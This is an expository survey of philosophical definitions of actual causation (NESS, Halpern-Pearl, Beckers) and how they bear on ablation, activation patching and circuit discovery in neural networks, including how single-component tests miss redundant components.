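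If two people carelessly start separate fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it, the legal but-for test would excuse both people. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed an alternative, which Wright developed from 1985 as the NESS test. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually existed. It need only be necessary for that set to be sufficient, even if other sufficient sets existed. Each fire therefore counts as a cause, as does each of two simultaneous throws.

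*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) objects that the NESS test has trouble with Suzy and Billy because it doesn't define "sufficient". Wright's answer was that a set is sufficient only if it meets every condition of a causal law that produces the outcome, and that logically entailing the outcome isn't enough. In *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, Beckers (2020) expresses this with structural equations, treating each equation as a summary of causal laws. A condition directly causes a value of $E$ if it and some other actual conditions together guarantee that value through $E$'s own equation, but the others alone do not. A condition is a NESS cause if a chain of direct causes leads from it to the outcome.

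This version correctly counts Suzy's throw, and not Billy's, as a cause in late preemption. Suzy's throw guarantees her hit, and her hit guarantees the shattering. A chain from Billy's throw to the shattering would have to include his rock hitting the intact bottle, which didn't happen.

But the definition uses chains, so the boulder problem returns. The boulder guarantees the ducking and the ducking guarantees survival, so the boulder counts as a NESS cause of survival. Beckers also notes the strange result that if Suzy had not thrown, her not throwing would count as a cause of the shattering, since it let Billy's rock hit.

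Beckers fixes this by also requiring that a NESS cause have an alternative that would not have led to the outcome by the same route or by part of it. Suzy's throw meets this condition because it leads to the outcome through her hit, while her not throwing would have led there by a route that also includes Billy's hit. The boulder fails the condition, so it no longer counts as a cause of the hiker's survival. The hiker survives the boulder by ducking, but would have survived without it with no intermediate step, and that direct route counts as part of the route through ducking.

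### The Halpern-Pearl definition in its modified form

Halpern and Pearl published their original definition in 2001 and updated it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then made it considerably simpler. Under the modified definition, a set of variables $X$ with actual values $x$ is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- $X$ really had the values $x$, and the outcome really happened.
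- For some set $W$ of other variables, holding $W$ at its actual values and changing $X$ to some other values $x'$ prevents the outcome.
- No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

Woydt and colleagues call $W$ the contingency set. If $W$ is empty and $X$ is a single variable, the second condition is the same as the but-for test, so everything that passes the but-for test is still a cause.

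In the late-preemption case both children throw, Suzy's rock hits ($SH = 1$), and Billy's does not hit the intact bottle ($BH = 0$). To test Suzy's throw, let $W$ contain only $BH$ and hold it at 0. Then change $ST$ from 1 to 0 and recompute the rest:

$$SH = ST = 0, \qquad BH = 0 \text{ (held)}, \qquad BS = SH \lor BH = 0$$

The bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. The but-for test misses this because it lets $BH$ change to 1.

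To test whether Billy's throw is a cause, we change $BT$ from 1 to 0. Suzy still throws and her rock still hits, so the bottle breaks whichever variables are held at their actual values. The bottle would survive only if $SH$ were held at 0, and *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) points out that this isn't allowed because $SH$ was actually 1. Billy's throw can't be part of a larger cause either, because any set of variables whose change prevents the shattering must include Suzy's throw or her hit. Since changing either of those is enough alone, the third condition removes Billy's throw from the set.

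When the two hits are simultaneous, by contrast, neither throw is a cause on its own. If $ST$ changes to 0, Billy's throw still breaks the bottle, and holding his throw or his hit at its actual value of 1 only ensures this. Changing both throws to 0 keeps the bottle intact, and no smaller change does, so the pair of throws is the cause and each throw is part of it.

Halpern suggests that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes under this definition. Distinguishing causes from their parts is useful because it separates overdetermination from cases in which both factors are needed. If a forest fire needs both a match and lightning, each is a cause, but if either would have been enough, the cause is the two together and each is only part of it.

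The definition also covers larger groups. In the Curie case with ten documents, the set of all ten would be the cause, and each document would be part of it. For the twelve heads that each add 1 to a logit difference of 7.5, any eight heads form a cause, so the same answer has 495 different causes.

Halpern defends holding facts fixed by noting that people who blame Suzy point to the fact that her rock hit the bottle and Billy's didn't. *Causality Without Causal Models* grants that the idea seems ad hoc at first, but finds it useful well beyond cases like this one. For example, holding everything off a path at its actual value shows what a cause does along that path.

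*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) includes an example where the same step gives a sensible answer. A bank rejects all women who apply for loans and checks only men's credit. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. A man with her credit would have failed the check, and a woman with better credit would still have been rejected, so neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test. But Alice never failed a credit check. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender was a cause. Her credit was not a cause, because better credit would not have helped her whichever facts about her case we held fixed.

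### The original definition

The original definition lets $W$ take values it never had. To test one of two simultaneous throws, one can therefore suppose that the other child didn't throw. Each throw then passes the but-for test, so each is a full cause.

This freedom would also make Billy's late throw a cause, because we could suppose that Suzy didn't throw. The original definition prevents this by also requiring that the outcome still occur when any of the remaining variables return to their actual values, with the candidate cause at its actual value and $W$ at its supposed values. If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy does, but $BH$ returns to its actual value of 0, the bottle survives, so Billy's throw fails this condition, while Suzy's throw meets it.

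Mark Hopkins and Pearl showed that the original definition still counted too many things as causes. In their example, a prisoner dies if one person loads a gun and a second person fires it, or if a third person loads and fires another gun. The first person loads the gun, the second doesn't fire, and the third kills the prisoner. The original definition counts loading the unfired gun as a cause of death, because it lets us suppose that the second person fired and the third did not. The 2005 update added a condition to exclude this. The modified definition excludes it without an added condition, because the only action it supposes was different is the candidate cause.

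### The choice of variables and their values

The modified definition's verdicts depend on which variables the model includes. In the example of a fire that either a match or lightning could have started, Halpern adds three variables: "lightning only", "match only" and "both". The fire occurs if any of the three is 1, so the new model predicts a fire in exactly the same circumstances as the old one. In the actual case, the lightning and the match both occur, so "lightning only" and "match only" are 0. If those two are held at 0 and the lightning is removed, "both" also becomes 0 and there is no fire. The same is true if the match is removed. Adding the variables therefore changes the lightning and the match from parts of a cause to separate causes.

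If the model adds only the variable "match only", lightning becomes the sole cause and the match is not even part of a cause. Halpern considers this an advantage, because the variables express what the person asking wants to know. Someone who includes the mechanism cares how the fire started, not just whether it did. That is reasonable, but a claim about actual causes is then incomplete without a list of the variables.

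Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on which values the variables can take. In one example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. Dyrkolbotn points out that the NESS test and the modified definition both deny that Jane was a cause, because changing Julie's dose to zero would save Bob without any change to Jane's. But if Julie's only alternative were half a dose, the two doses would still add up to a lethal one. Saving Bob would then require changing both, so Jane would become part of the cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's status should depend on what Julie could have done.

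Researchers who ablate components face the same problem. Suppose one head is strong enough to produce an answer alone and another is half as strong. Replacing the strong head's output with zero might change the answer, while replacing it with an average might leave enough of its effect for the weak head to make up the difference. The ablation method would then determine whether the weak head is part of a cause.

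Some definitions of causation also depend on how one writes the equations. Causation theorists usually want to avoid this, since differently written equations can describe the same mechanism. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) criticizes a definition by Andreas and Günther for this. Adding the empty clause "$C$ or not $C$" to every equation makes every variable count as a descendant of $C$, although it doesn't change how the system behaves.

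### Same equations, different judgments

In an example that Halpern takes from Hitchcock, Assassin decides not to poison Victim's coffee. Bodyguard, who doesn't know this, adds an antidote, and Victim survives. Either the restraint or the antidote would have been enough for Victim to survive, so the equation has the same form as the one for two simultaneous throws. The modified definition gives the same answer, that the restraint and the antidote together caused the survival and each is part of the cause. Yet most people would say that the antidote did nothing, while few would say the same of a rock that helped break a bottle.

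Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded from problems of this kind that causation must involve more than structural equations, and he added information about what is normal. In a later version with Hitchcock, a hypothetical situation counts as evidence for a cause only if it is at least as normal as the actual one. The antidote matters only if Assassin uses poison and Bodyguard does nothing, a situation that arguably fails this requirement.

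In a harder variant of the story, Assassin adds the poison only because Bodyguard has already added the antidote, perhaps to make Bodyguard look good. If one holds the poison fixed and removes the antidote, Victim dies, so the modified definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival. But Bodyguard's act created the only danger it prevented. Considering normality helps here too, because the test relies on a world in which Assassin adds the poison even though Bodyguard hasn't acted, which contradicts the story.

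A neural network can have this structure. Suppose a head adds 4 to the score for "Warsaw", a later head responds by subtracting 4, and everything else adds 2. The score is 2, and switching off the first head leaves it at 2 because the later head then has nothing to cancel. But if the later head is held at $-4$, switching off the first lowers the score to $-2$ and changes the answer. The modified definition therefore counts the first head as a cause, even though the two heads' contributions sum to zero. What would count as normal is less clear in a network than in a story about poison.

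Different mechanisms can also have identical equations. Brad Weslake describes a lamp with three switches, each with three positions, that lights if at least two switches are in the same position. Halpern compares it with a lamp that lights if at least one position is unused, which always gives the same result. Suppose one switch is at 1 and two are at $-1$. The switch at 1 seems irrelevant to the first lamp lighting, but it seems reasonable to call it a cause of the second lamp lighting, along with the other two switches. Halpern distinguishes the cases by adding variables for the mechanism, which again makes the verdict depend on the modeler.

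### Whether sufficiency needs its own clause

Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, argues that repeated revisions to fit examples have moved the Halpern-Pearl definitions away from the original idea that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Beckers defines six kinds of sufficiency and two kinds of necessity, which combine into twelve definitions of causation. One is equivalent to the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, but none is equivalent to the original or updated version.

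The modified definition uses the weakest kind of sufficiency, which requires only that the cause and the facts held fixed lead to the outcome when everything else runs as it actually did. They always do, because the outcome happened, so the definition needs no separate condition for sufficiency. Beckers prefers a stronger requirement. The cause, together with some actual facts, must guarantee each step of a route to the outcome, whatever the variables off that route do. A different value of the cause must fail to guarantee the outcome along that route or any part of it.

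An example from Rosenberg and Glymour shows why this matters. A gang leader shoots a victim and orders a follower to shoot at the same moment. The follower always obeys, and either bullet would kill. With $D$ for the leader, $X$ for the follower and $Y$ for the death:

$$X = D, \qquad Y = X \lor D$$

In one example, a follower shoots a victim only if a leader does, and either bullet would be fatal. If the leader had not acted, neither would have fired, so the leader passes the but-for test. The follower fails it because the leader's bullet would still have killed the victim. The pair is not a minimal cause, since changing the leader's action alone would have prevented the death. The follower is therefore not even part of a cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result morally intolerable and report that Halpern accepts it. Under Beckers's preferred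 definition, the follower's shot is a cause because it guarantees the death whatever the leader does.

This structure could easily occur in a neural network, though the moral objection doesn't apply there. An early head might write "Warsaw" into the residual stream, and a later head might read it and write it again. If either copy is enough for the answer, only the early head is a cause under the modified definition.

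A researcher can identify the later head as part of a cause, without a new definition of causation, by adding a separate variable $P$ for the early head's direct connection to the output, with $P = D$ and $Y = P \lor X$. Cutting both the direct connection and the later head now changes the answer, but cutting either alone does not, so the two together form a cause. The early head is still a cause. This approach works only if the researcher knows to include the connection.

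### What carries over to a neural network

The table applies each theory to the examples. The NESS answers use Beckers's formal version, and "follower" means the gang member who obeys.

| Theory | Two simultaneous throws | Assassin and Backup | Suzy's rock arrives first | Is the boulder a cause of survival? | Is the follower a cause of death? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Neither | Neither | Neither | No | No |
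| Lewis's chains (1973) | Neither | Assassin | Neither | Yes | No |
| Mackie's INUS condition, with his extra requirements | Neither | Depends on the meaning of "sufficient" | Depends on the meaning of "sufficient" | No | No |
| NESS | Each | Assassin | Suzy | Yes | Yes |
| Original Halpern-Pearl | Each | Assassin | Suzy | No | Yes |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | The pair; each is part of the cause | Assassin | Suzy | No | No |
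| Counterfactual NESS, and Beckers's preferred 2021 definition | Each | Assassin | Suzy | No | Yes |

Researchers can carry out the central step of the modified definition directly in a network. They save every component's output from the original run, then switch off one component while holding others at their saved outputs. In the Curie case, if the second head was silent in the original run and would have started only as a backup, holding it silent and switching off the first head changes the answer, so the first head is a cause. If both heads were writing "Warsaw", the answer stays the same when the first is switched off and the second is held at its saved output. Switching off both changes the answer, so the pair is the cause. Ordinary ablation of one head leaves the answer unchanged in both cases.

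For training documents, the corresponding facts are the parameter updates that the other documents actually produced. Removing one document's update while keeping the others fixed differs from retraining without that document, because during retraining the updates from later documents can compensate for its absence.

Lewis's chains of dependence carry over less well to networks, where dependence is usually not transitive. Beckers's stronger kind of sufficiency is also hard to apply, because few attention heads could guarantee an answer whatever the other components did. A large enough output from another component could overwhelm them. Researchers would have to limit the test to outputs that the other components plausibly produce, and the result would then depend on which outputs they counted as plausible.

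A researcher who knows every equation in a network still has to choose which variables to use. The network's computation can be divided into layers, heads, neurons or connections, and each division is accurate. The gang example shows that moving from heads to connections can change which components count as causes. Many applications to neural networks use even coarser models. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) explain crashes of a simulated self-driving car with a model that treats its neural controller as a black box and has one layer of variables for the obstacles and another for the outcome. They describe this two-layer form as standard. Such a model can't distinguish preemption from overdetermination because it has no variables for intermediate events, like Billy's miss, that could be held fixed.

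Finding causes is hard even when all the equations are known. Halpern proved that checking whether a single variable is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time in every case. In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) found all the minimal causes of small networks' predictions, but in terms of at most 28 yes-or-no input variables, not internal components. In 68.7% of cases, the prediction had more than one minimal cause, so a method that returns a single cause would usually leave others out. This percentage doesn't measure redundancy, because two factors that are both needed also count as two causes.

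## Why testing one component at a time misses redundant components

Researchers seldom know which components to test together, so they usually ablate or patch each one in turn and list the ones that change the output. Mueller argues that this systematically misses redundant causes, which would make the resulting list biased as well as incomplete.

### Mueller's argument

If interpretability researchers mostly intervene on one component at a time, and redundancy is common in neural networks, then ablation finds fewer of the real causes than researchers expect, and nobody knows how many are missing or of what kind. Two rocks seldom hit a bottle at the same instant, but the neurons in an MLP layer all act at once, and there are so many of them that some are probably redundant because they have similar effects on later components.

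Mueller's evidence for the second premise is indirect. Earlier studies found duplicated information in trained language models, even about abstract features such as grammatical agreement. Engineers can also delete many of a model's connections, or train a smaller model to imitate it, with little loss in performance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a theoretical reason to expect redundancy. On hierarchical data, gradient descent tends toward symmetric solutions that spread predictive power over several components, so the others can compensate when one is ablated.

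Successful pruning doesn't show that the deleted parts were redundant causes, because a model can also do without parts that never did anything. Similarly, two neurons can carry the same information without either being enough to produce the answer. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model. Preemption had better support, because researchers had already observed backup heads.

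Mueller also thinks preemption is easier to search for. Researchers can ablate the components they have already found and then test the rest again, a procedure that *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) develops. Mueller writes that ordinary ablation would find the main component and miss only its backup, but this is true only if the backup is weaker than the main component. If the backup is perfect, the first round of tests finds neither component and researchers have nothing to ablate before the second, as is always the case with overdetermination.

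Some apparent redundancy comes from narrow test data. In one of Mueller's examples, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both feed a component that predicts the names of countries. On questions that contain both kinds of term, the two neurons could look interchangeable. More varied questions would reveal the difference, because some would activate only one neuron.

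Mueller's answer to the objection that a search can afford to miss a few components is that the misses may be concentrated in the more redundant kinds of feature. He had no data on this in 2024, but some later results suggest that redundancy does vary:

- *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports single-head ablations of the ability to copy text, in models of four sizes at two points in training. By the end of training, no single head in the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters had a large enough effect to count. The smallest group whose joint ablation destroyed the ability grew from one or two heads in small or early models to three in large, late ones.
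- *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for components that represent whether something is alive. After the researchers removed the main circuit from each of four models, the same search found almost nothing that could replace it.
- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests of every subset of selected groups of neurons. Alternative sets were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

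The studies used different methods, so their results are only loosely comparable. But the copying result alone counts against the objection, because it implies that single ablations miss the most in large, fully trained models, which are the ones people use.

### An OR gate and an AND gate

A small example shows what each kind of test can detect. Two components with outputs $A_1$ and $A_2$ feed a third, whose response $y$ follows one of these rules:

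$$\text{OR: } y = \min(1, A_1 + A_2) \qquad \text{AND: } y = \max(0, A_1 + A_2 - 1)$$

Under either rule, the response is 1 in the actual run, where both inputs are 1, and 0 in the baseline, where both are 0. The table also includes a third rule, the average $y = (A_1 + A_2)/2$, which is additive in the inputs.

| Measurement for either input | OR | AND | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in $y$ when one input is ablated in the actual run | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
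| Rise in $y$ when one input is restored in the baseline | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient of $y$ in the actual run | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ablating the inputs one at a time misses both inputs of the OR gate, because the other input alone keeps the response at its maximum. By contrast, restoring them one at a time identifies both inputs of the OR gate but misses both inputs of the AND gate, because restoring one without the other has no effect.

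The gradient measures how fast the response changes when an input changes slightly. In the OR gate, the inputs sum to 2, past the point where the response levels off, so the gradient is zero. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used a network equivalent to this OR gate to show that ablation and gradients both underestimate inputs whose contribution has saturated.

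Saturation can make a gradient misleading even when there is only one cause. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the input is entirely responsible for the output. Setting $x$ to 0 would reveal this, because the output would drop to 0. But in the OR gate, ablating one input leaves the output unchanged, so a gradient corrected to agree with ablation would still miss both inputs.

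Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, both inputs equal $\alpha$ at each point on the path, so their sum is $2\alpha$. The OR gate's gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, while the AND gate's is 0 and then 1, so both gradients average 0.5.

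The method therefore finds both inputs of the OR gate but does not show that they are redundant. Its scores must add up to the total change in the response, which is 1, and inputs that play identical roles must get equal scores. Any method with these two properties gives each input 0.5 under all three rules. Telling the rules apart requires a measure of how one input's effect depends on the other, such as an interaction score.

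Testing more values of each input doesn't solve the problem if only one input changes at a time. A smooth version of the OR gate makes this easy to see:

$$y = 1 - (1 - A_1)(1 - A_2)$$

When either of two inputs is enough to produce a response of 1, the response can be written as $1 - (1 - A_1)(1 - A_2)$ for inputs of 0 or 1. A component that ignores both inputs and always responds with 1 differs from this by $(1 - A_1)(1 - A_2)$, which is zero whenever either input is 1. Testing one input leaves the other at 1, so the result is the same for two redundant causes as for two irrelevant components.

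In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) prove more general results of this kind, including for components that feed into one another. When the first component affects the second linearly, single-component patching cannot detect certain terms in the formula for the output. For two components, a cubic polynomial has 10 coefficients, and patching one component at a time determines only 7 independent combinations of them, leaving 30% undetermined. For five components, there are 56 coefficients and patching determines only 16 independent combinations, leaving 71.4% undetermined.

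These figures apply to idealized connections. Kadu and colleagues also examined 185 runs of GPT-2 small and two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Patching one component at a time always detected some of the interaction, because the activations didn't lie on exact lines. But in 171 of the runs, the interaction predicted by the connection measured more than ten times as large, in mean square, when they patched both components together.

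Two components may not interact, even when single tests would barely detect an interaction between them. In the IOI task, "Name Mover" heads copy the right name to the output, and "S-Inhibition" heads steer them away from the repeated name. Kadu and colleagues changed an S-Inhibition head and measured whether a given change to a Name Mover's output still had the same effect. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. Testing this Name Mover alone would therefore have predicted its effect well even after the S-Inhibition head changed. The test covered one connection in a small model, and Kadu and colleagues treat it as exploratory.

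### Noising and denoising

In activation patching, the direction of the patch determines which row of the table the experiment resembles. Noising copies activations from a corrupted run into a clean run, where the model gives the right answer, and checks what breaks the behavior. Denoising copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted one and checks what restores it. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, noising tests which activations are necessary to maintain the behavior, and denoising tests which are sufficient to restore it. Noising therefore finds both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse.

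Their example is an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising finds the head, the neuron and the vectors for both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron needs both words, and restoring the head brings back only "Nobel", while restoring the vector for "Peace" brings back only "Peace".

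Restoring the neuron works because its saved activation contains the result of everything before it. A component that passes the denoising test may therefore depend completely on earlier components that fail it. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that denoising identifies a cross-section of a circuit, whereas noising identifies the parts the circuit needs to work. A researcher who used only denoising would find redundant heads but could miss the steps that supply their input.

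Denoising can also give false positives when the metric is a logit difference. Suppose the corrupted prompt swaps the two names, which changes the logit difference from 3.5 to $-3.5$. A patch that damages the model until it prefers neither name raises the difference to 0. This looks like recovering half of the original behavior, although the patch restored none of it. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits of the individual answers for this reason.

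Denoising handles overdetermination well, but its accuracy on preemption depends on why the backup didn't contribute. If a backup head was inactive in the clean run, copying its output into the corrupted run restores nothing, so denoising correctly identifies the head that produced the answer and leaves out the backup. In a case like late preemption, the backup head did write "Warsaw", but a later component blocked it because the main head had written first. The main head doesn't trigger that block in the corrupted run, so restoring the backup's output brings back the answer. Denoising would then count the backup as a cause even though it contributed nothing to the original answer.

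Mueller recommends using both directions and extends the idea to cases without a matching pair of prompts. Researchers would ablate a component when it is active and inject a high activation when it isn't, and would count it as a cause if either change had the expected effect. Injection can reveal an inactive backup by showing that it can produce the answer when activated. This helps find every component that could produce a behavior, but it also includes components that did not produce it on this occasion.

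### Attribution patching and saturation

Patching each component separately requires one run of the model per component. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied a faster approximation called attribution patching. It multiplies the change that a patch would make to a component by the gradient of the metric $m$ in the clean run:

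$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component at once. The researcher can then run the actual patch on the highest-scoring components. This removes false positives but misses any component whose estimate is wrongly close to zero.

Kramár and colleagues found two common sources of such false negatives. One is saturated attention. An attention head scores each earlier position by comparing a query vector with a key vector, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. When a weight is close to 1, the softmax curve is almost flat. For example, if only one key varies and its position's score leads by 7, the weight is 0.999 and the slope is about 0.0009. A patch that lowers the score by 8 would reduce the weight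 by 0.73, but the gradient-based estimate is a reduction of about 0.007. They fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it. The correction takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

The other source is cancellation. Suppose a component adds 5 to the metric directly but causes later components to subtract 4.5, so its true effect is 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is $5 - 4.95 = 0.05$, a tenth of the real value. GradDrop addresses this by repeating the estimate once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked, and averaging the absolute values. Blocking the layer that does the subtracting exposes the direct contribution. In tests on the language model Pythia-12B, the softmax correction accounted for most of the improvement for attention components, while GradDrop recovered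 some neurons whose effects the original method had badly underestimated.

Both corrections are meant to approximate the result of patching one component at a time. In the OR gate, that result is zero for each input, so even a perfect approximation would miss both. Kramár and colleagues note that patching gives less weight to components when later ones compensate for them, and that they don't count these as false negatives in their evaluation. GradDrop may recover some of them, since one of its estimates leaves out the compensating layer.

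Redundancy can also occur within a single attention head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) compares this to a firing squad in which either of two soldiers would kill the prisoner. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that both supply "Warsaw". If an experimenter removes one position's score, softmax gives all the weight to the other and the output stays the same. The gradient for each score is also zero, because it depends on how far that position's contribution differs from the head's average, and here they are equal. Recomputing the softmax exactly for one position doesn't help, since changing that position alone has no effect. The paper's remedy is to calculate gradients as if attention were more evenly spread. Positions without "Warsaw" then pull the average away from what the two redundant positions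 supply, so the gradients for those two scores are no longer zero.

Other researchers apply integrated gradients to the connections between components. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *EAP-GP* that, for one connection in the IOI task, the gradient was close to zero during the first and last fifths of the straight path. With only five points sampled along the path, much of the calculation is wasted on these flat regions. Their method chooses a path that avoids them, and it improved circuit faithfulness by up to 17.7%. Faithfulness is how well a circuit reproduces the model's behavior when the rest of the model is ablated. A circuit can be faithful with only one of several redundant connections, so the improvement doesn't show that the method recovers them all.

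### Which search methods find which gates

Redundancy matters more for completeness. A circuit is complete if it includes everything that contributes to the behavior, even parts that matter only when others are removed. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyze circuits as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates, where each gate consists of connections into the same component. In an ADDER gate, each connection contributes separately and the contributions sum.

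They compare three kinds of automated search. Each finds every connection of an ADDER gate in either direction, but their results for the other gates differ:

| Search method | OR gate, noising | AND gate, noising | OR gate, denoising | AND gate, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | One connection | All | All | One connection |
| Linear estimation | None | All | All | None |
| Learned masks | One connection | All | All | One connection |

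Greedy search removes connections one at a time and restores a connection only if removing it had a large effect. In an OR gate with two connections, removing the first changes nothing, so the search leaves it out. Removing the second then breaks the gate, so the search restores it. Which connection survives depends only on the order of testing. In the earlier example of twelve heads that each add 1 to a logit difference of 7.5, a greedy search that checked only whether the answer changed would discard the first seven heads it tested and keep the last five.

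Linear estimation, which includes attribution patching, evaluates each connection with all the others in place, so with noising it finds none of an OR gate's connections. Learned-mask methods give every connection an adjustable weight and train the weights to preserve the model's output with as few connections as possible. Training therefore keeps one connection of an OR gate, which is enough to preserve the output, and drops the others. The starting values of the weights determine which one remains. Chen and colleagues confirmed the whole pattern on a one-layer, two-head transformer that they built to implement each gate.

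Mueller's conclusion therefore needs a qualification, because only tests that restore each component before removing the next miss an entire group of redundant causes. A search that leaves removed components out as it proceeds usually finds one cause from each group, although which one it finds is arbitrary.

Chen and colleagues propose running each search in both directions, noising and denoising, and combining the two resulting circuits. This roughly doubles the work but avoids testing combinations. Comparing the circuits also helps classify connections. Those found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. The two circuits must be about the same size, or the larger one will contain ADDER connections that the smaller one lacks, and the comparison will misclassify them.

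This classification fits linear estimation better than the other two methods. A greedy search with noising finds one connection from each OR gate. Denoising finds that connection too, so the rule would wrongly count it as part of an ADDER gate. The same problem affects one connection from each AND gate when the search uses denoising.

To test the classification, Chen and colleagues removed either one or two connections into the same component of GPT-2 small during the IOI task. They used KL divergence to measure how far the model's output probabilities moved, and repeated the test 30 times for each receiving component. For AND gates, removing two connections had about the same effect as removing one. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect. Removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect, as they predicted. That last result is weak evidence because connections were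 labeled OR partly for not appearing in the noising circuit.

Removing whole circuits gives a less circular test. Across three tasks and circuit sizes from 100 to 5,000 connections, the model did worse after losing a circuit found with both noising and denoising than after losing one of the same size found with noising alone. The difference was largest for linear estimation, the method that finds no OR connections by noising. These results would be expected if noising misses redundant connections and the model continues to use them after the circuit is removed.

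The combined procedure also gave more consistent circuits. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For IOI circuits with 5,000 connections found by greedy search, noising alone produced about 127 more disagreements than the combined procedure. The difference was about 510 with learned masks and 15 with linear estimation. Linear estimation doesn't choose arbitrarily among OR connections, so its small difference fits the explanation that such choices cause the disagreements. The difference for learned masks could have another explanation, because the combined version averages two separately trained masks, and averaging tends to reduce random variation whether or not a circuit contains OR gates.

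The gates that greedy search found in the IOI task also fit what the heads do. OR gates mostly join components with the same function. For example, several induction heads, which detect repeated patterns, feed the same S-Inhibition head. AND gates tend to join components with different functions. An induction head, for instance, needs both a head that detects a repeated word and one that supplies the preceding word. The three main Name Mover heads add their contributions to the output, so they should be easier to detect by ablating one head at a time than the interchangeable heads that feed earlier parts of the circuit.

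These results don't establish how common redundancy is. Greedy search found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while the other two methods found far fewer OR connections. Chen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to ranking connections by their individual effects, which are small in an OR gate. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output overall.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not significantly more faithful than those found by noising, which makes a practical advantage hard to demonstrate. Their analysis predicts this for greedy search and learned masks, because one connection from each OR gate is enough to reproduce the behavior. But linear estimation finds none of these connections by noising, and adding denoising clearly improved its faithfulness.

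Removing a behavior, unlike reproducing it, requires finding every connection of an OR gate. *CLUE* (2025) applies the combined procedure to unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. If an unlearning method disables only one of two redundant paths, the model can still produce the answer through the other.

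## Whether language models contain several sufficient circuits for one task

Mueller noted that nobody had demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model. Two studies from 2026 have since come close, one with whole circuits and one with small groups of neurons, but neither quite demonstrates it. In the first, each circuit can produce the answer when the rest of the model is switched off, but not when the rest is switched on. The second shows that several groups of neurons can each change an answer, but not that each can produce it.

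### Two circuits with few connections in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for several circuits for the same task in GPT-2 small. They divided the model into about 32,500 connections among its heads, MLP layers, input and output. They used a learned-mask search whose training objective rewards circuits that do the task, that are small, and that the model cannot do the task without. To find a second circuit, they added a penalty for reusing connections from the first:

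$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $E$ is the set of all connections, $R$ is the set of connections the earlier circuit used, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the new circuit becomes more likely to keep connection $e$.

On the IOI task, the search found circuit A with 1,158 connections and circuit B with 1,289. When run alone, with all other connections set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one in every sentence. The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appeared in either. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other sets of test prompts, covering grammar and Python code, the overlap between paired circuits ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%.

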